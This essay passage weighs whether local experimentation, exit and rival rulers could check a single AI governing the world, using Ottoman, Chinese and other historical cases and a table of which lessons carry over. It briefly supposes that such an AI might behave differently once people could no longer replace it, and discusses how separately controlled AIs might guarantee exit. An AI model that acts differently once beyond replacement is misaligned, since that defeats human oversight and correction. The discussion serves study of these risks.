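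The Ottoman Empire also tolerated a good deal of variety. For centuries its Christian and Jewish communities ran many of their own courts and schools, under arrangements that differed by place and period. But the communities' leaders needed the sultan's approval. When Greeks revolted in 1821, the sultan's government hanged the Orthodox patriarch of Constantinople, even though the patriarch had condemned the revolt. A Christian could become a Muslim, but a Muslim who left Islam risked execution. In 1844 the sultan promised to stop these executions after Britain and other European powers pressed him to. If an AI governed the whole world, there would be no foreign powers to put that kind of pressure on it.

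These cases suggest which of the historical evidence applies to communities under a governing AI:

| Historical evidence | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Chinese localities tested policies with Beijing's permission | Yes. Communities could discover better rules, and the AI could spread them |
| Beijing ended household farming in Anhui in 1962 | Yes. The AI could stop a successful trial |
| Families chose between American towns | Partly. People could escape a community's rules but not the AI's |
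| Bayle published in Rotterdam what France had banned | No. Every printer would be under the same authority |
| Refugees found protection under a rival ruler | No. There would be no rival ruler |

Even the Chinese evidence may be too encouraging. China's leaders changed their minds about household farming only after Mao's death, and they always needed farmers to feed the country. A governing AI would not die of old age, and it might not need the food that farmers grow. But its designers could make it more willing than Mao was to admit a mistake, and it would have no faction or career to protect. Nobody knows how reliably they could do this, and it would be hard to test beforehand because an AI might behave differently once people could no longer replace it.

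A written guarantee that people may leave would help only if somebody could enforce it against the AI. One possibility is to keep several governing AIs under separate control, so that people could move between them. The AIs would have to differ enough to avoid sharing the same errors, and at least one would have to accept newcomers who had little work to offer. Each would also need its own computers, energy and defences to protect refugees from the others, which are the same things it would need to compete in an arms race.
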